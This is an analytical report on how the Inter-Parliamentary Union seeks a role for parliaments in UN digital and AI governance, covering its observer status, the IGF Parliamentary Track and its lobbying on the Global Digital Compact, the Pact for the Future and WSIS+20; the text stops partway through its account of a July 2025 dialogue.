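# The Inter-Parliamentary Union in UN digital and AI governance

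## The IPU's standing at the UN and its case for involving parliaments

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the world organization of national parliaments. Its members are the parliaments themselves, not governments or individual legislators. Frédéric Passy of France and William Randal Cremer of Britain founded it in 1889, when representatives of nine parliaments met in Paris to talk about peace. At the United Nations, governments negotiate and parliaments have no seat. The IPU has sought a role for parliaments in UN work on the internet and artificial intelligence (AI) by acting as an observer at the General Assembly, co-organizing a yearly meeting of legislators, petitioning governments over texts under negotiation, and contributing to the UN's new bodies on AI. How much it can gain from these efforts depends on its standing at the UN and the strength of its argument.

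Nearly all national parliaments belong to the IPU. BGIPU (2026), the IPU's British group, reports that the parliament of Naoero, the Pacific island state also known as Nauru, became the 184th member in October 2026 at the IPU's Assembly in Arusha, Tanzania. By the IPU's count of 189 national parliaments in the world, five are not members. The IPU's *Impact Report 2025* also counts 15 regional parliamentary bodies as associate members. The members meet twice a year in an Assembly that adopts resolutions. The resolutions are not binding, but the IPU asks a third of its members each year to report on what they have done.

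The IPU has a President, who is a serving legislator, and a Secretary General, who runs its staff. Milton Dick, Speaker of the Australian House of Representatives, won the presidency in October 2026 for a three-year term, succeeding Tulia Ackson of Tanzania (Takwa, 2026, *IPU chief prioritises youth, climate change*). On 1 July 2026, Anda Filip succeeded Martin Chungong of Cameroon, who had been Secretary General for 12 years. She is the first woman to hold the post (BGIPU, 2026).

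The UN processes that concern the IPU here are recent, and they overlap:

- In 2019 legislators began to meet at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly open meeting on internet policy, in a programme called the Parliamentary Track.
- In December 2023 the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, published an interim report, and the IPU sent the group written input the following March.
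- In September 2024 the Advisory Body published its final report, and UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, whose annex, the Global Digital Compact, sets out shared commitments on digital technology and AI.
- In October 2024 the IPU Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI, democracy, human rights and the rule of law, the basis of what the IPU has since told the UN on the subject.
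- In August 2025 the General Assembly, by resolution 79/325, created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested parties.
- In December 2025 the General Assembly finished its twenty-year review (WSIS+20) of the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005, and extended the summit's mandate to 2035.
- In July 2026 the Global Dialogue met for the first time, in Geneva, with representatives of El Salvador and Estonia in the chair, as United Nations (2026) had announced.

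A high-level review of the Compact follows in 2027 and 2028. The results of the Dialogue will feed into that review, according to *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), an IPU briefing note for parliaments.

### What an observer may do

The IPU has been an observer at the General Assembly since 2002. Governments had to request this status on its behalf. The Assembly's legal committee considered the request in the same sitting as requests for four other organizations, including the Asian Development Bank, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Considers Requests by Organizations for General Assembly Observer Status*.

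In resolution 57/32 of 19 November 2002, printed as the UN General Assembly's *Observer status for the Inter-Parliamentary Union in the General Assembly* (2003), the Assembly invited the IPU to "participate in the sessions and the work of the General Assembly" as an observer. An Assembly decision of 1994 had confined observer status to states and intergovernmental organizations, and a union of parliaments is neither in the ordinary sense. The Assembly seems to have got round this by stressing that the IPU was one of a kind. Two days later it adopted a companion resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Inter-Parliamentary Union* (2003), which refers to the IPU's "unique inter-State character". That resolution lets the IPU circulate its official documents in the Assembly, provided the UN bears no cost. The Assembly added that this set no precedent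 for other observers.

As an observer, the IPU may attend meetings, speak and circulate its resolutions to diplomats. Unlike member states, it has no vote and no seat in the negotiations over a text's wording. If it wants a UN resolution to mention parliaments, it has to find a government willing to propose the phrase and enough others willing to keep it. *Enhancing the role of parliaments*, an IPU conference report written after the Pact, says that observer status gives no "place at the UN negotiating table" and that influence comes from "working closely with supportive UN Member States".

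Non-governmental organizations instead have consultative status. Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council, one of the UN's main organs, to consult them, and the status gives them access to that Council but not to the General Assembly. The IPU therefore has better access, but its legal footing is weaker in one respect. The Charter provides for consulting non-governmental organizations but does not mention parliaments, so the IPU's place depends on Assembly resolutions, which governments adopt and could change.

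### The national and global routes

The IPU describes two "tracks" for parliaments to reach the UN, one national and one global. It traces both to a declaration by the first World Conference of Speakers of Parliament in 2000.

On the national route, a parliament works through its own government. The IPU first tells the parliament what is under discussion at the UN. The parliament can then hold a hearing on the government's negotiating position, or question the country's ambassador to the UN while talks continue. It can also ask for some of its members to join the national delegation. After the government has agreed to a text, the parliament passes whatever laws and budgets the text requires and checks how the government carries it out. Where the UN has a country team, legislators can also contribute to the plan that the team agrees with the government.

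Any of these steps can fail. The IPU says that the route works only as well as a parliament's oversight powers and capacities allow. It also asks for its papers to be circulated more widely, so that they are not "confined within each national IPU group", meaning the legislators who handle a parliament's IPU business. Governments decide who sits in their delegations, so before the Geneva meetings of July 2026 the IPU could only encourage legislators to approach their governments and "seek inclusion".

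At the global level, the IPU speaks for its members. They first agree on a position, normally as a resolution of the IPU Assembly. The IPU then presents that position at the UN with what it calls a single voice, in speeches, circulated documents and conversations with diplomats. It also holds an annual Parliamentary Hearing tied to a major UN process and organizes meetings of legislators alongside UN conferences. The meeting at the UN climate conference COP31 in November 2026 drew about 500 participants from 65 countries, more than 250 of them parliamentarians, according to BGIPU (2026). At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the IPU co-hosted a side event on parliamentary oversight. These side meetings do not give parliamentarians a role in the conferences themselves, and attendance figures do not show whether any delegation changed its position.

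The national and global routes can lead to conflicting positions. A legislator on the national route may press for whatever their parliament wants, while on the global route the IPU can say only what its members have already agreed. This favours general positions, and it means that a parliament that lost the argument inside the IPU is represented by a view it opposed.

### The argument and the objections to it

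The IPU says it was the first parliamentary organization to argue that the UN could deliver for people only if it included parliaments in both making decisions and carrying them out. The argument is that governments negotiate at the UN without consulting their legislatures, which must later pass the laws and approve the funding, and that legislatures leave many commitments unfulfilled because they had no part in making them. Parliaments should therefore take part earlier, while the text can still be changed.

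It is hard to say how often governments negotiate without consulting their legislatures. The IPU recommends that parliaments hold hearings before every major UN meeting and regular sessions with their country's UN ambassador, which suggests that most don't already do this, but it gives no count. The usual objection to involving parliaments at the UN is that governments already answer to them at home. In a parliamentary system, a government that loses the confidence of the legislature falls, and a minister who signs something unpopular in New York can expect criticism. On this view, a separate parliamentary voice at the UN represents the same voters twice.

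The reply is that a parliamentary hearing held after the government has agreed to a text may embarrass a minister, but it comes too late to change the text. A parliament also includes the opposition, while a government speaks for the majority that supports it. The objection seems much stronger against the global route than against the national one, because the national route is domestic accountability at an earlier stage.

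The best-supported step in the argument is that parliaments must act after governments make international commitments. According to IPU (2026), legislators at the WSIS Forum in July 2026 described this as an institutional responsibility, because parliaments turn those commitments into national law, approve the budgets, and hold governments and industry to account. This is clearly right for a treaty that needs ratification or new legislation. But the Global Digital Compact is not a treaty, so it does not need parliamentary ratification, and governments can carry out much of such a text through executive policy.

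This weakens the claim that nothing can happen without parliaments, but it also means that legislators never get a ratification vote at which they could send a bad text back, so they could affect the wording only during drafting. The IPU makes a related point about AI in its briefing note for Geneva, saying that the frameworks and standards now emerging "will set the terms within which domestic AI legislation and national oversight operate". In April 2026 an IPU standing committee accordingly called on parliaments to engage in UN processes while norms are still in development. The committee's motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), also reports that more than 60 parliaments have taken significant action on AI, which includes legislation, special committees, inquiries and engagement in public consultations. That is about a third of the IPU's membership.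 Many of the others lack the means. Earlier involvement is of limited use to a parliament with no staff who can understand the draft, and legislators in Geneva asked for technical advice and research support, above all for parliaments in the Global South.

The IPU's case has the least evidence for its claim that leaving parliaments out causes commitments to fail. The IPU notes in its strategy for 2027–2031 that only 35% of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track. Governments fall short on those goals for many reasons, including lack of money and war, and the figure does not separate countries whose parliaments had a say from those whose parliaments had none. Comparing the two groups would be the way to test the claim. Without that comparison, the claim is reasonable but unproven, since a legislature that helped shape a commitment may well be more willing to fund it but may also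 have weakened it first.

In *AI is a question of power*, an opinion piece for the AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026, Chungong wrote that parliaments make law, hold power to account and also offer "proximity to the people affected". Legislators hear from workers who have lost jobs to automation and from parents worried about what their children see online. The IPU claims that parliaments add legitimacy because of this proximity, and Chungong wanted them to be a "standing feature" of international AI governance.

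The UN Charter gives parliaments no role, and the IPU says member states are keen to keep the UN intergovernmental. It thinks a Charter amendment "highly improbable" and expects the present arrangements to last for many years. It therefore proposes to make more of those arrangements, with the help of commitments such as Action 55 of the Pact for the Future, in which states undertook to deepen the UN's engagement with national parliaments. This is realistic, but it concedes a good deal, because the IPU argues that parliaments belong in UN decision-making and its programme leaves the decisions with governments.

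Advocates of a UN parliamentary assembly, by contrast, object that the IPU asks for too little. The legal scholars Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss have argued for a global assembly that citizens would elect directly. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, which Andreas Bummel helped to start in 2007, would begin with national legislators and move to direct elections later. In their view, an observer that relays the agreed positions of parliaments leaves citizens without representatives of their own. They also argue that an advisory assembly would not require amending the Charter, because Article 22 allows the General Assembly to create subsidiary organs by a vote. The political obstacle would remain, since the votes belong to the governments that want the UN to stay intergovernmental.

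One problem with the IPU's claim to legitimacy is that some member parliaments are neither freely elected nor able to check their executive. There is evidence of this in the IPU's own records. In 2025 its Committee on the Human Rights of Parliamentarians examined the cases of 1,027 legislators in 58 countries, and 83% of them belonged to the opposition. In the same year the IPU ran an induction workshop for members of Niger's Advisory Council for the Refoundation, an appointed body that sits in place of the parliament dissolved after the 2023 coup. The IPU had by then restored Niger's rights as a member. Bromund (2009), in *Why the United States Should Not Join the Inter-Parliamentary Union*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, recalled that the founders wanted regular contact between parliamentarians "from established democracies". The IPU has long since given up that restriction.

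The IPU defends the change as a way to strengthen parliaments. Its strategy commits it to an inclusive approach based on dialogue and peer learning, and it holds that parliaments need "the power, capacity and will" to do their work, which those in transition are unlikely to acquire in isolation. Membership also lets the IPU's human rights committee raise complaints with the parliaments concerned. The UN itself seats every government however it came to power, so the IPU is no laxer than the body it addresses. These arguments are persuasive as a defence of open membership but less so as a defence of the global route, because a single voice that includes appointed councils cannot claim a better democratic mandate than the General Assembly has. The national route avoids this problem, at least for countries whose parliaments are free.

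The United States Congress is the most conspicuous absentee from the IPU. A 1998 law ended American membership unless the Secretary of State certified that the country's yearly dues would not exceed $500,000. The Secretary never did so, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, and the 1935 act authorizing participation lapsed in October 1999. A bill in the 2021–2022 Congress would have authorized a return and paid the dues, according to LegiList's *United States Inter-Parliamentary Union Participation Act*. The parliaments that have joined since the start of 2025 are those of Belize, Brunei Darussalam and Naoero.

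So when the IPU speaks at the UN for the world's parliaments, it does not speak for the US Congress, which has authority over many of the largest AI companies and had no vote on the IPU's AI resolution. Congress can still question the State Department about its position at the UN without the IPU's help. Individual members of Congress can also take part in IPU events. The IPU listed Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on oversight of advanced AI, as a speaker for *Extreme risks from AI*, its online seminar on limits to dangerous AI. A legislator who takes part this way brings her own expertise and her vote in Washington, but has no mandate from Congress.

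## The Parliamentary Track at the Internet Governance Forum

The IPU takes part in the UN's digital work most regularly through the Parliamentary Track, a programme for legislators at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups also attend the forum, which makes no binding decisions. At the end of the programme, the legislators issue an output document, a few pages of requests to parliaments, UN bodies, technology companies and the IPU itself.

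The parliamentary track is open to whichever legislators accept the invitation. It has no fixed seats and holds no votes, unlike a parliamentary assembly, so the organizers judge from the discussion whether the legislators agree. The legislators cannot commit their parliaments or governments, so they are not negotiating a treaty. Unlike speakers on an ordinary conference panel, they produce a document, which enters the formal record of the IGF and which the organizers send to all national parliaments.

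### Organizers and attendance

The IGF Secretariat, part of the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, runs the track with the IPU and, in some years, the host country's parliament. According to IGF's *Parliamentary Track Presentation* (2025), the IPU sent the official invitations for 2025, and the organizers developed the programme from legislators' suggestions. The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, was the third organizer that year and hosted the legislators in Oslo for an evening about its own work on AI.

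The 2025 meeting, in Lillestrøm near Oslo, drew close to 120 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff from more than 30 countries (IGF, 2026). Representatives of the European and Pan-African Parliaments also attended. The IGF counted 3,344 on-site participants from 165 countries at the whole forum, so legislators and their staff made up less than 4% of them. Thirty countries is only about a sixth of the IPU's membership.

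The track reaches some legislators whom the IPU's membership does not. The US Congress is outside the IPU, but a member of California's State Assembly spoke at the 2025 round table. Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Session Closing* lists the Speaker and three other members of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council among the speakers at the 2024 closing session in Riyadh. The king appoints that council, so the track is no stricter than the IPU about who counts as a parliamentarian.

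### From Berlin to a year-round programme

Legislators first met at the IGF in Berlin in 2019, to discuss cybersecurity, the digital economy and human rights, and held a round table the following year. In 2021 the organizers expanded the programme by adding online preparatory sessions before the annual meeting in Katowice, according to the IGF's history of the track. A regional meeting in Africa followed in 2022. By 2023 there were also regional sessions in Europe and in Asia and the Pacific.

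Latin American legislators have met most often on AI. In June 2024, 30 legislators from eight countries attended a summit in Buenos Aires to work towards a common regional position, according to IGF's *Regional Summit of Parliamentarians* (2024). At the fourth of these summits, in Montevideo on 24 March 2026, legislators from nine countries issued a declaration and set up a permanent platform for cooperation on digital governance. Participants mostly exchanged national experiences, according to IGF's *4th Regional Parliamentary Summit on the Future of Digital Governance* (2026). A legislator from El Salvador described the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which has its own budget. An Ecuadorian member presented a bill to ban social media for children under 15, and others doubted that platforms could verify ages without harming privacy. Business representatives warned that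 strict national rules would hurt small exporting economies, while speakers on human rights answered that the harm to children was already evident and that action could not wait for better forecasts.

At least one participant, the Peruvian legislator Pariona (2026), sent a written report on the summit to the authorities of the Congress in Lima two days later.

West African legislators launched their own network on internet governance, WAPNIG, in Dakar in July 2024, and it now serves as the regional track. Members adopted WAPNIG's *Communique* (2026) by consensus at the network's third annual meeting, in Freetown on 14 and 15 May 2026. The *Communique* states that legislators who cannot understand digital bills cannot exercise democratic control over the technology. It calls for accountability rules for AI in public decision-making, and for African data centres to reduce dependence on Western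 platforms. The meeting also included an "AI Sprinter" workshop, apparently based on the course that Google and the UN Economic Commission for Africa had offered at the African IGF a year earlier. Using a Google course would be somewhat at odds with the aim of reducing that dependence.

The IPU has had little visible part in this regional growth. It co-organizes the annual global meeting, but the IGF Secretariat arranges the regional ones with local partners, which in Tanzania in 2025 included the African Union and Germany's development agency. The legislators in Montevideo named the IPU as an outside partner, alongside companies and universities. Most legislators may not have heard of these meetings, despite their number. In a transcribed session of the 2025 track, one speaker said that parliamentarians' participation in Latin America's regional and local forums was "not very high" (IGF,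 2025).

### How the 2025 output document came about

The organizers write the output document and the legislators comment on it. In 2025 Celine Bal of the IGF Secretariat and Andy Richardson of the IPU drafted it with colleagues and circulated the draft on the morning of 24 June, the second and last day. Three of the track's six sessions took place that day, so the draft could reflect only about half of the discussion. Legislators sent written comments, and Richardson went through them at the closing session, which was already running late. The transcript, IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2025), is live captions with some errors, but the course of the discussion is clear.

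Richardson proposed accepting several additions on the environmental impact of technology, the inclusion of women, children and people with disabilities, and the balance between security and freedom of expression. All are in the final text, IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2025). For instance, its preamble mentions the high energy consumption of AI systems, and a later paragraph calls for parliaments to promote energy-efficient infrastructure in line with the Paris Agreement.

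Richardson also reported proposals to delete the references to the IGF, to participation in international processes and to civil society, but did not say who had made them. He thought the deletions went against the majority view and invited anyone who disagreed to explain. Nobody defended the deletions, and the references stayed.

An Algerian legislator, who seems to have spoken for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean, then stated three reservations:

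- Each country should regulate the digital space according to its own society and culture.
- Freedom of expression needed balancing against the fight against disinformation.
- Parliaments on the southern and eastern shores of the Mediterranean needed help to apply the principles.

The final preamble notes that each parliament regulates "in accordance with its own legal, cultural and societal frameworks", which is close to what the Algerian participant had requested. A paragraph on sharing good and bad practices covers the balance with free expression, and the request for help became a more general call to support parliaments in the Global South. The sovereignty clause, at least, looks like a concession, though only a comparison with the morning's draft could prove that these phrases were new. The document also encourages the development of "harmonized legal frameworks" across borders. Both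 provisions could stay because the text is not binding, whereas treaty negotiators would have had to reconcile them.

A Kenyan legislator said that after years of general talk, members urgently wanted specific instruments, and perhaps treaties or universally binding conventions. The final document goes no further than a call for enhanced international cooperation.

This way of drafting is quick, and a single delegation can get a sentence into the text with one intervention. But the staff of two secretariats decide what the consensus is and make the last edits after the legislators have gone. The IPU is also one of the bodies to which legislators address requests in the document, so its own official helps write those requests. This helps because the official knows what the IPU can deliver, but it also reduces the chance of a request that would embarrass the organization.

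### AI in the documents of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Legislators use AI differently in the three most recent documents. The table compares the 2025 text with the IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* from 2023 and 2024.

| Meeting | Main points on AI | Request to the IPU on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, October 2023 | Transparency, safety and human control; better local data; "sandboxes" for testing AI legislation | Support a global dialogue among parliaments on AI governance and regulation |
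| Riyadh, December 2024 | An international governance framework for AI; exchange of information on national laws; a minimum code of ethics for new technologies | Report in 2025 on what parliaments had done to follow up the IPU's AI resolution |
| Lillestrøm, June 2025 | Disinformation and online harms, including deepfakes; researchers' access to data from generative AI systems; energy use | Publish regular progress reports on the resolution |

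In Kyoto, the legislators treated AI mainly as a subject for parliaments to learn about. They worried that it would widen the digital divide in regions and cultures with little data of their own, and they welcomed the European Union's AI Act, then in preparation, as an example of law that works across borders.

The Riyadh text has the clearest position on international governance. In it, legislators called on parliaments to work with their governments "to push for consensus among UN Member States" on an AI framework. This national route was a sensible choice for a group with no access to UN negotiations. The text came three months after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, when they still had to decide which AI institutions to create.

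Six months later, the Lillestrøm document did not repeat that call. It mentions AI throughout, but mostly as a source of false content or a tool against it. This is probably because the document followed the sessions, and by February 2025 the organizers had settled on freedom of expression, disinformation and online harms as the topics. The track also has no standing membership to return to the previous year's demands, so each document starts more or less afresh. The General Assembly created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI two months after Lillestrøm, so a repeated call might still have reached governments in time.

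### What became of the requests

The IPU did what the Kyoto legislators had asked. It held a conference on parliaments and responsible AI in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025, together with the Malaysian parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the UN Development Programme. Some 200 legislators, parliamentary staff and experts attended, according to the IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025). But the conference came two years after the request, and by then the IPU had its own reasons to hold it, including its AI resolution of October 2024. The Kyoto document may have encouraged the IPU, but it is hard to credit the document with more.

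To build in some accountability, the legislators in Riyadh invited parliaments, UN organizations and others to report on progress and obstacles, and asked the IGF and the IPU to compile the answers into a joint report for the June 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway. No such report seems to have appeared. The IGF's programme for the meeting has no item for it, nobody mentioned it at the closing session, and the legislators did not renew the request in their new document. Six months was a short time to collect answers from nearly 200 parliaments, but the report's absence still matters because it was the obvious place to find out whether any parliament had pressed its government for an international AI framework.

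The legislators in Riyadh had also asked the IPU to report on what parliaments had done about its AI resolution and its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments*, which cover parliaments' own use of AI. Richardson gave at best a partial answer at the closing session in Lillestrøm, saying that the IPU was tracking AI policy and inviting members to a session the next day, where speakers from the European Parliament, Egypt and Uruguay would describe their work on AI regulation. The legislators repeated the request in the 2025 document, now for regular published reports, but they set no date and addressed it to the IGF, UN bodies and "other stakeholders" as well as the IPU, so each can more easily leave the task to the others.

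The IPU is well placed to write these reports. Its Statutes require members to report every year on their follow-up to its resolutions, according to the forum of southern African parliaments (SADC PF, 2025). In practice, the IPU asks a third of its members to report each year, so a first complete round would take three years.

The legislators had more success with a smaller request, that the IPU convey their conclusions to the July 2025 world conference of Speakers of Parliament. In a report for that conference, IPU (2025) summarized the Riyadh document in one sentence, as a call for inclusive regulation, agile legislation, stronger institutions and cooperation on the Global Digital Compact. The sentence leaves out the international AI framework, which was the most specific thing the legislators had said about AI at the UN.

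The organizers have also acted on the request for more regional tracks. They appear to meet requests to hold meetings or pass on messages, which are their ordinary work, far more readily than requests to check what parliaments and UN bodies have done. At the closing session in 2025, one participant asked whether the group could review progress on each point in six months, because talk "loses the power of its content if not followed by action". At another IGF, an Egyptian participant asked for a table of what delegates had already done, observing that they always said great things. Richardson did not promise a review. He replied, reasonably, that responsibility was shared and lay first with the legislators, who could raise questions in their own parliaments.

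### Counting parliamentary action on AI

The IPU's online tracker, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), is the nearest thing to a progress report. IPU staff first compiled it in February 2025 and update it monthly with information from parliaments. It covered 57 countries by December 2025 and 68 by 25 May 2026, a little over a third of the world's national parliaments.

The IPU lists a country once its parliament has taken almost any action on AI, including holding an inquiry, setting up a working group or discussing policy. In July 2025 Colombia enacted a law with heavier penalties for identity fraud that uses AI, and in March 2026 Cyprus passed legislation against AI-generated deepfakes. Burkina Faso is also listed because its unelected transitional assembly questioned a minister about AI in a plenary session. The entry for Denmark includes resolutions that the parliament did not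 adopt, including one for an independent AI oversight board.

The tracker is most useful as a directory. A legislator drafting a deepfake bill can see which other parliaments have tried to legislate on the subject and what their bills contained. At the 2025 closing session, an Egyptian participant asked the IPU and the IGF for something similar covering all digital legislation, modelled on an online map of climate laws.

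The total is much less informative. It can only rise, since a country stays on the list after a single seminar, and part of the increase may come from the IPU learning of older activity. Some entries are also out of date. Canada's still says a committee is discussing Bill C-27, the government's 2022 AI bill, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. A short entry does not always mean a parliament has neglected AI, because the EU's AI Act leaves its member states with less to legislate.

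The count also cannot show that parliaments are carrying out the IPU's resolution. Australia's Senate opened its AI inquiry in March 2024 and Bahrain's upper chamber approved an AI law in April, both before the IPU adopted the resolution. To measure the resolution's effect, the IPU would have to ask parliaments which recommendations they had taken up and why. The IPU wrote in a notice for an online seminar on the subject that most parliaments were still working out how to organize their work on AI.

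### Plans for Nairobi

The next track is due at the IGF's 21st annual meeting, in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December 2026, the first since the General Assembly made the forum permanent. The theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility", and the IGF expects more than 9,000 participants and 250 sessions. It plans sessions for legislators at the regional and annual meetings, with a wider group of partners. Kenya's parliament will be one of the hosts if the organizers follow their usual practice.

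The West African legislators want their Freetown priorities, including AI training and accountability rules, on the agenda. The members who met in Montevideo hope their new platform will give Latin American and Caribbean parliaments a stronger voice in global discussions. The request for regular reports on the IPU's AI resolution will be almost 18 months old when the meeting opens.

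## What the IPU sought and obtained in the Global Digital Compact, the Pact for the Future and WSIS+20

Legislators at the Parliamentary Track write their own document, and no government has to accept it. Diplomats, however, negotiate the main UN texts on digital policy line by line, and the IPU can only ask for parliaments to be mentioned. It has had three chances to do so since 2023: the Global Digital Compact, the Pact for the Future and the WSIS+20 review.

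People at the UN use "input" to such texts loosely to mean a statement, a request for particular wording, or wording that governments adopted. A statement may contain no request, and governments can ignore a request without replying.

| Text | IPU statement | Wording the IPU requested | Wording governments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | None known | None known | Apparently nothing on parliaments |
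| Pact for the Future, September 2024 | Speech by the IPU President, once the text was final | A role for parliaments in the chapter on global governance and elsewhere | Action 55, on deeper UN engagement with national parliaments |
| WSIS+20 outcome, December 2025 | Dialogue in July and statement in October 2025 | Provisions for systematic parliamentary engagement in WSIS and the IGF | Nothing on parliaments |

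### The Global Digital Compact

The UN gathered written views on the Compact until April 2023. Its *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists more than 150 submissions, from governments, UN agencies, Google, the LEGO Group and private individuals, but none from the IPU. The IPU could instead have spoken at the informal consultations in New York, as International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy and elections, did (Casas-Zamora, 2023, *Statement by International IDEA at the UN Global Digital Compact Informal Consultations*). But there seems to be no record of an IPU statement there, or of a formal IPU submission during the 2024 negotiations.

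Two documents come close to being an IPU request on the Compact. Martin Chungong, then the IPU's Secretary General, signed a statement by International Gender Champions, a network whose board he chaired, asking for a stand-alone goal on gender equality in the Compact. The request did not concern parliaments, and it did not succeed, since none of the Compact's five objectives is about gender alone. The legislators who met in Kyoto in October 2023 took note of the UN Secretary-General's policy brief on the Compact. According to the IGF text of their output document, they then called for "agile governance" of AI, a phrase taken from the brief, but made no requests of the governments about to negotiate the Compact.

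One reason may be that the IPU had no agreed position to present. The IPU Assembly adopted its AI resolution only in October 2024, a month after governments adopted the Compact. The IPU also seems to have put its effort into the Pact. In a briefing note of early 2024, it told legislators to insist on language about parliaments in the Pact, but suggested only that they consult their constituents on the Compact.

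The adopted Compact does not appear to mention parliaments. The IPU is also not on the list of organizations that have since endorsed it, though the United Nations says the list may be incomplete.

Many legislators heard about the Compact only after governments had agreed to it. At the Riyadh meeting of the Parliamentary Track in December 2024, an official from the office of the UN's technology envoy explained it to them, and several complained that they had no part in processes that would shape their countries' laws and budgets. "We cannot act effectively if we are not included or informed," said a South African delegate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Parliamentarians urged to bridge the global digital divide*. Part of that complaint applied to their own governments, which could have briefed their parliaments during the talks.

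### Action 55 of the Pact for the Future

Of the three texts, the Pact is the one the IPU has the best claim to have influenced. The first draft (the "zero draft"), released on 29 January 2024, did not mention parliaments, which the IPU found regrettable. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *The UN Summit of the Future* (2024), its New York office was working with several countries' permanent missions to the UN to add language on parliaments to the chapter on global governance. It also hoped for mentions elsewhere, for instance on young people's participation in politics.

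At the same time, the IPU sent national legislators a note asking them to seek briefings from their foreign minister or UN ambassador, press for wording on parliaments, including in the Pact's follow-up mechanism, and report back to its New York office. The note reached at least the board of the Danish parliament's IPU group, which filed it among its papers. It is not known how many legislators acted on it.

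Parliamentarians had little access to the negotiations. Observer delegations could share general views on the zero draft, as IISD (2024) reported, but governments held the first reading behind closed doors from 6 to 9 February and submitted their own amendments, according to Global Policy Forum's *Summit of the Future SOTF Process* (2024). On 8 and 9 February, about 200 parliamentarians from 50 countries were at UN headquarters for the annual hearing that the IPU organizes with the President of the General Assembly. The theme was armed conflict, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary Hearing at the United Nations* (2024). The hearing was therefore poorly suited to settling what the Pact should say about parliaments, and even less suited to discussing the digital annex.

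In Action 55 of the final Pact for the Future, governments undertook to deepen the UN's engagement with national parliaments in its "intergovernmental bodies and processes". It is reasonable to give the IPU much of the credit, since the zero draft did not mention the subject and the IPU was lobbying for exactly this. Governments exchanged amendments in closed session, so it is harder to say which mission proposed the clause or what the IPU had to give up to get it.

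The clause limits engagement to what is "in accordance with national legislation". This may simply be a reminder that each country, not the UN, decides how its parliament and government share foreign policy. It could also serve as an exemption, since a government whose laws leave foreign policy to the executive can say that it already complies. A parliament that is free to act could remove this obstacle itself by changing the law.

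The clause also treats parliaments mainly as helping to carry out agreements rather than to make them. Its one example of engagement is the work of the UN and the IPU in persuading parliamentarians "to maintain support for the implementation" of UN agreements. The word "including" before the example leaves room for earlier involvement, but the clause sets no procedure or deadline for it.

In an account that the IPU's British group published, BGIPU's *IPU messages on peace and global governance resonate at the United Nations* (2024), the IPU Secretariat described the clause more warmly, as "a strong commitment" and a way of making the global system more democratic and accountable. Tulia Ackson, then the IPU's President, was more exact in her speech to the summit on 23 September. In the text, *Statement by Dr. Tulia Ackson* (2024), she welcomed the "strong acknowledgement" of parliaments' role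 and described their contribution as supporting the implementation of UN agreements, but did not mention AI or the Compact. She said the "fine details" would come later in the Assembly's session, under its item on relations with parliaments and the IPU. There she hoped to find "more concrete ways" to keep parliaments aware of UN discussions, so that they could contribute through their governments as well as through the IPU.

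### From Action 55 to the Assembly's next resolution

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *IPU welcomes enhanced role for parliaments in UN Pact for the Future* (2024) called the resolution due under that item the "first major test" of the commitment. To prepare for the resolution, the UN Secretary-General wrote report A/79/837 of 27 March 2025 (United Nations, 2025), which is the seventh in a series and covers 2022 to 2024.

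The Secretary-General restated Action 55 and observed that about 80% of the Pact's commitments fall to member states, which would make parliaments essential to fulfilling them. He also went further than the Pact by encouraging the Assembly to consider standardizing how parliaments take part in major UN meetings, in a way that recognizes their "distinct role" compared with civil society and business. Each meeting now has its own arrangements, so the IPU has to negotiate a place every time. A standard rule would end that, but "encourage" and "consider" are weak wording for a recommendation.

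AI and the IGF do come up in the report, but as subjects for training and discussion:

- UNESCO, the IPU and the Parliamentary Track ran online workshops on AI for legislators from January to March 2024.
- The UN Development Programme and the IPU held an expert consultation on parliaments and digital policy in October 2024.
- More than 90 parliamentarians from over 35 countries discussed the Compact and the coming WSIS review in Riyadh.
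- The Parliamentary Track produced a toolkit on digital policy issues and the organizations that deal with them.

Several of the Secretary-General's recommendations concern women's representation, the special focus the Assembly had requested, but none concerns AI or the IGF.

The resolution, 79/319, followed in mid-2025. If it was to be the test of Action 55, the results should have shown in the next large negotiation on digital policy, WSIS+20. The Assembly had already set the rules for that review in resolution 79/277, on the same date as the Secretary-General's report. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on WSIS+20 review modalities* describes an ordinary intergovernmental negotiation, in which "all relevant WSIS stakeholders" could contribute views and governments would agree on the text.

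### The request to the WSIS+20 review

On 11 July 2025, at the end of the WSIS Forum in Geneva, the IPU and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held a 45-minute dialogue on the role of parliaments. Legislators from Egypt, Uruguay, Tanzania and Thailand spoke alongside the heads of both organizations. Rodrigo Goñi of Uruguay said that a parliament that only reacted to technology was "useless", because it could no longer keep up. Neema Lugangira of Tanzania pointed out that some technology companies sell more in a year than her country's economy produces. She wanted the ITU and the IPU to bring those companies' senior decision-makers to meet parliamentarians. Amira Saber of Egypt, whose bill on AI governance had the support of 60 colleagues, saw training legislators as a "huge role" for the IPU.

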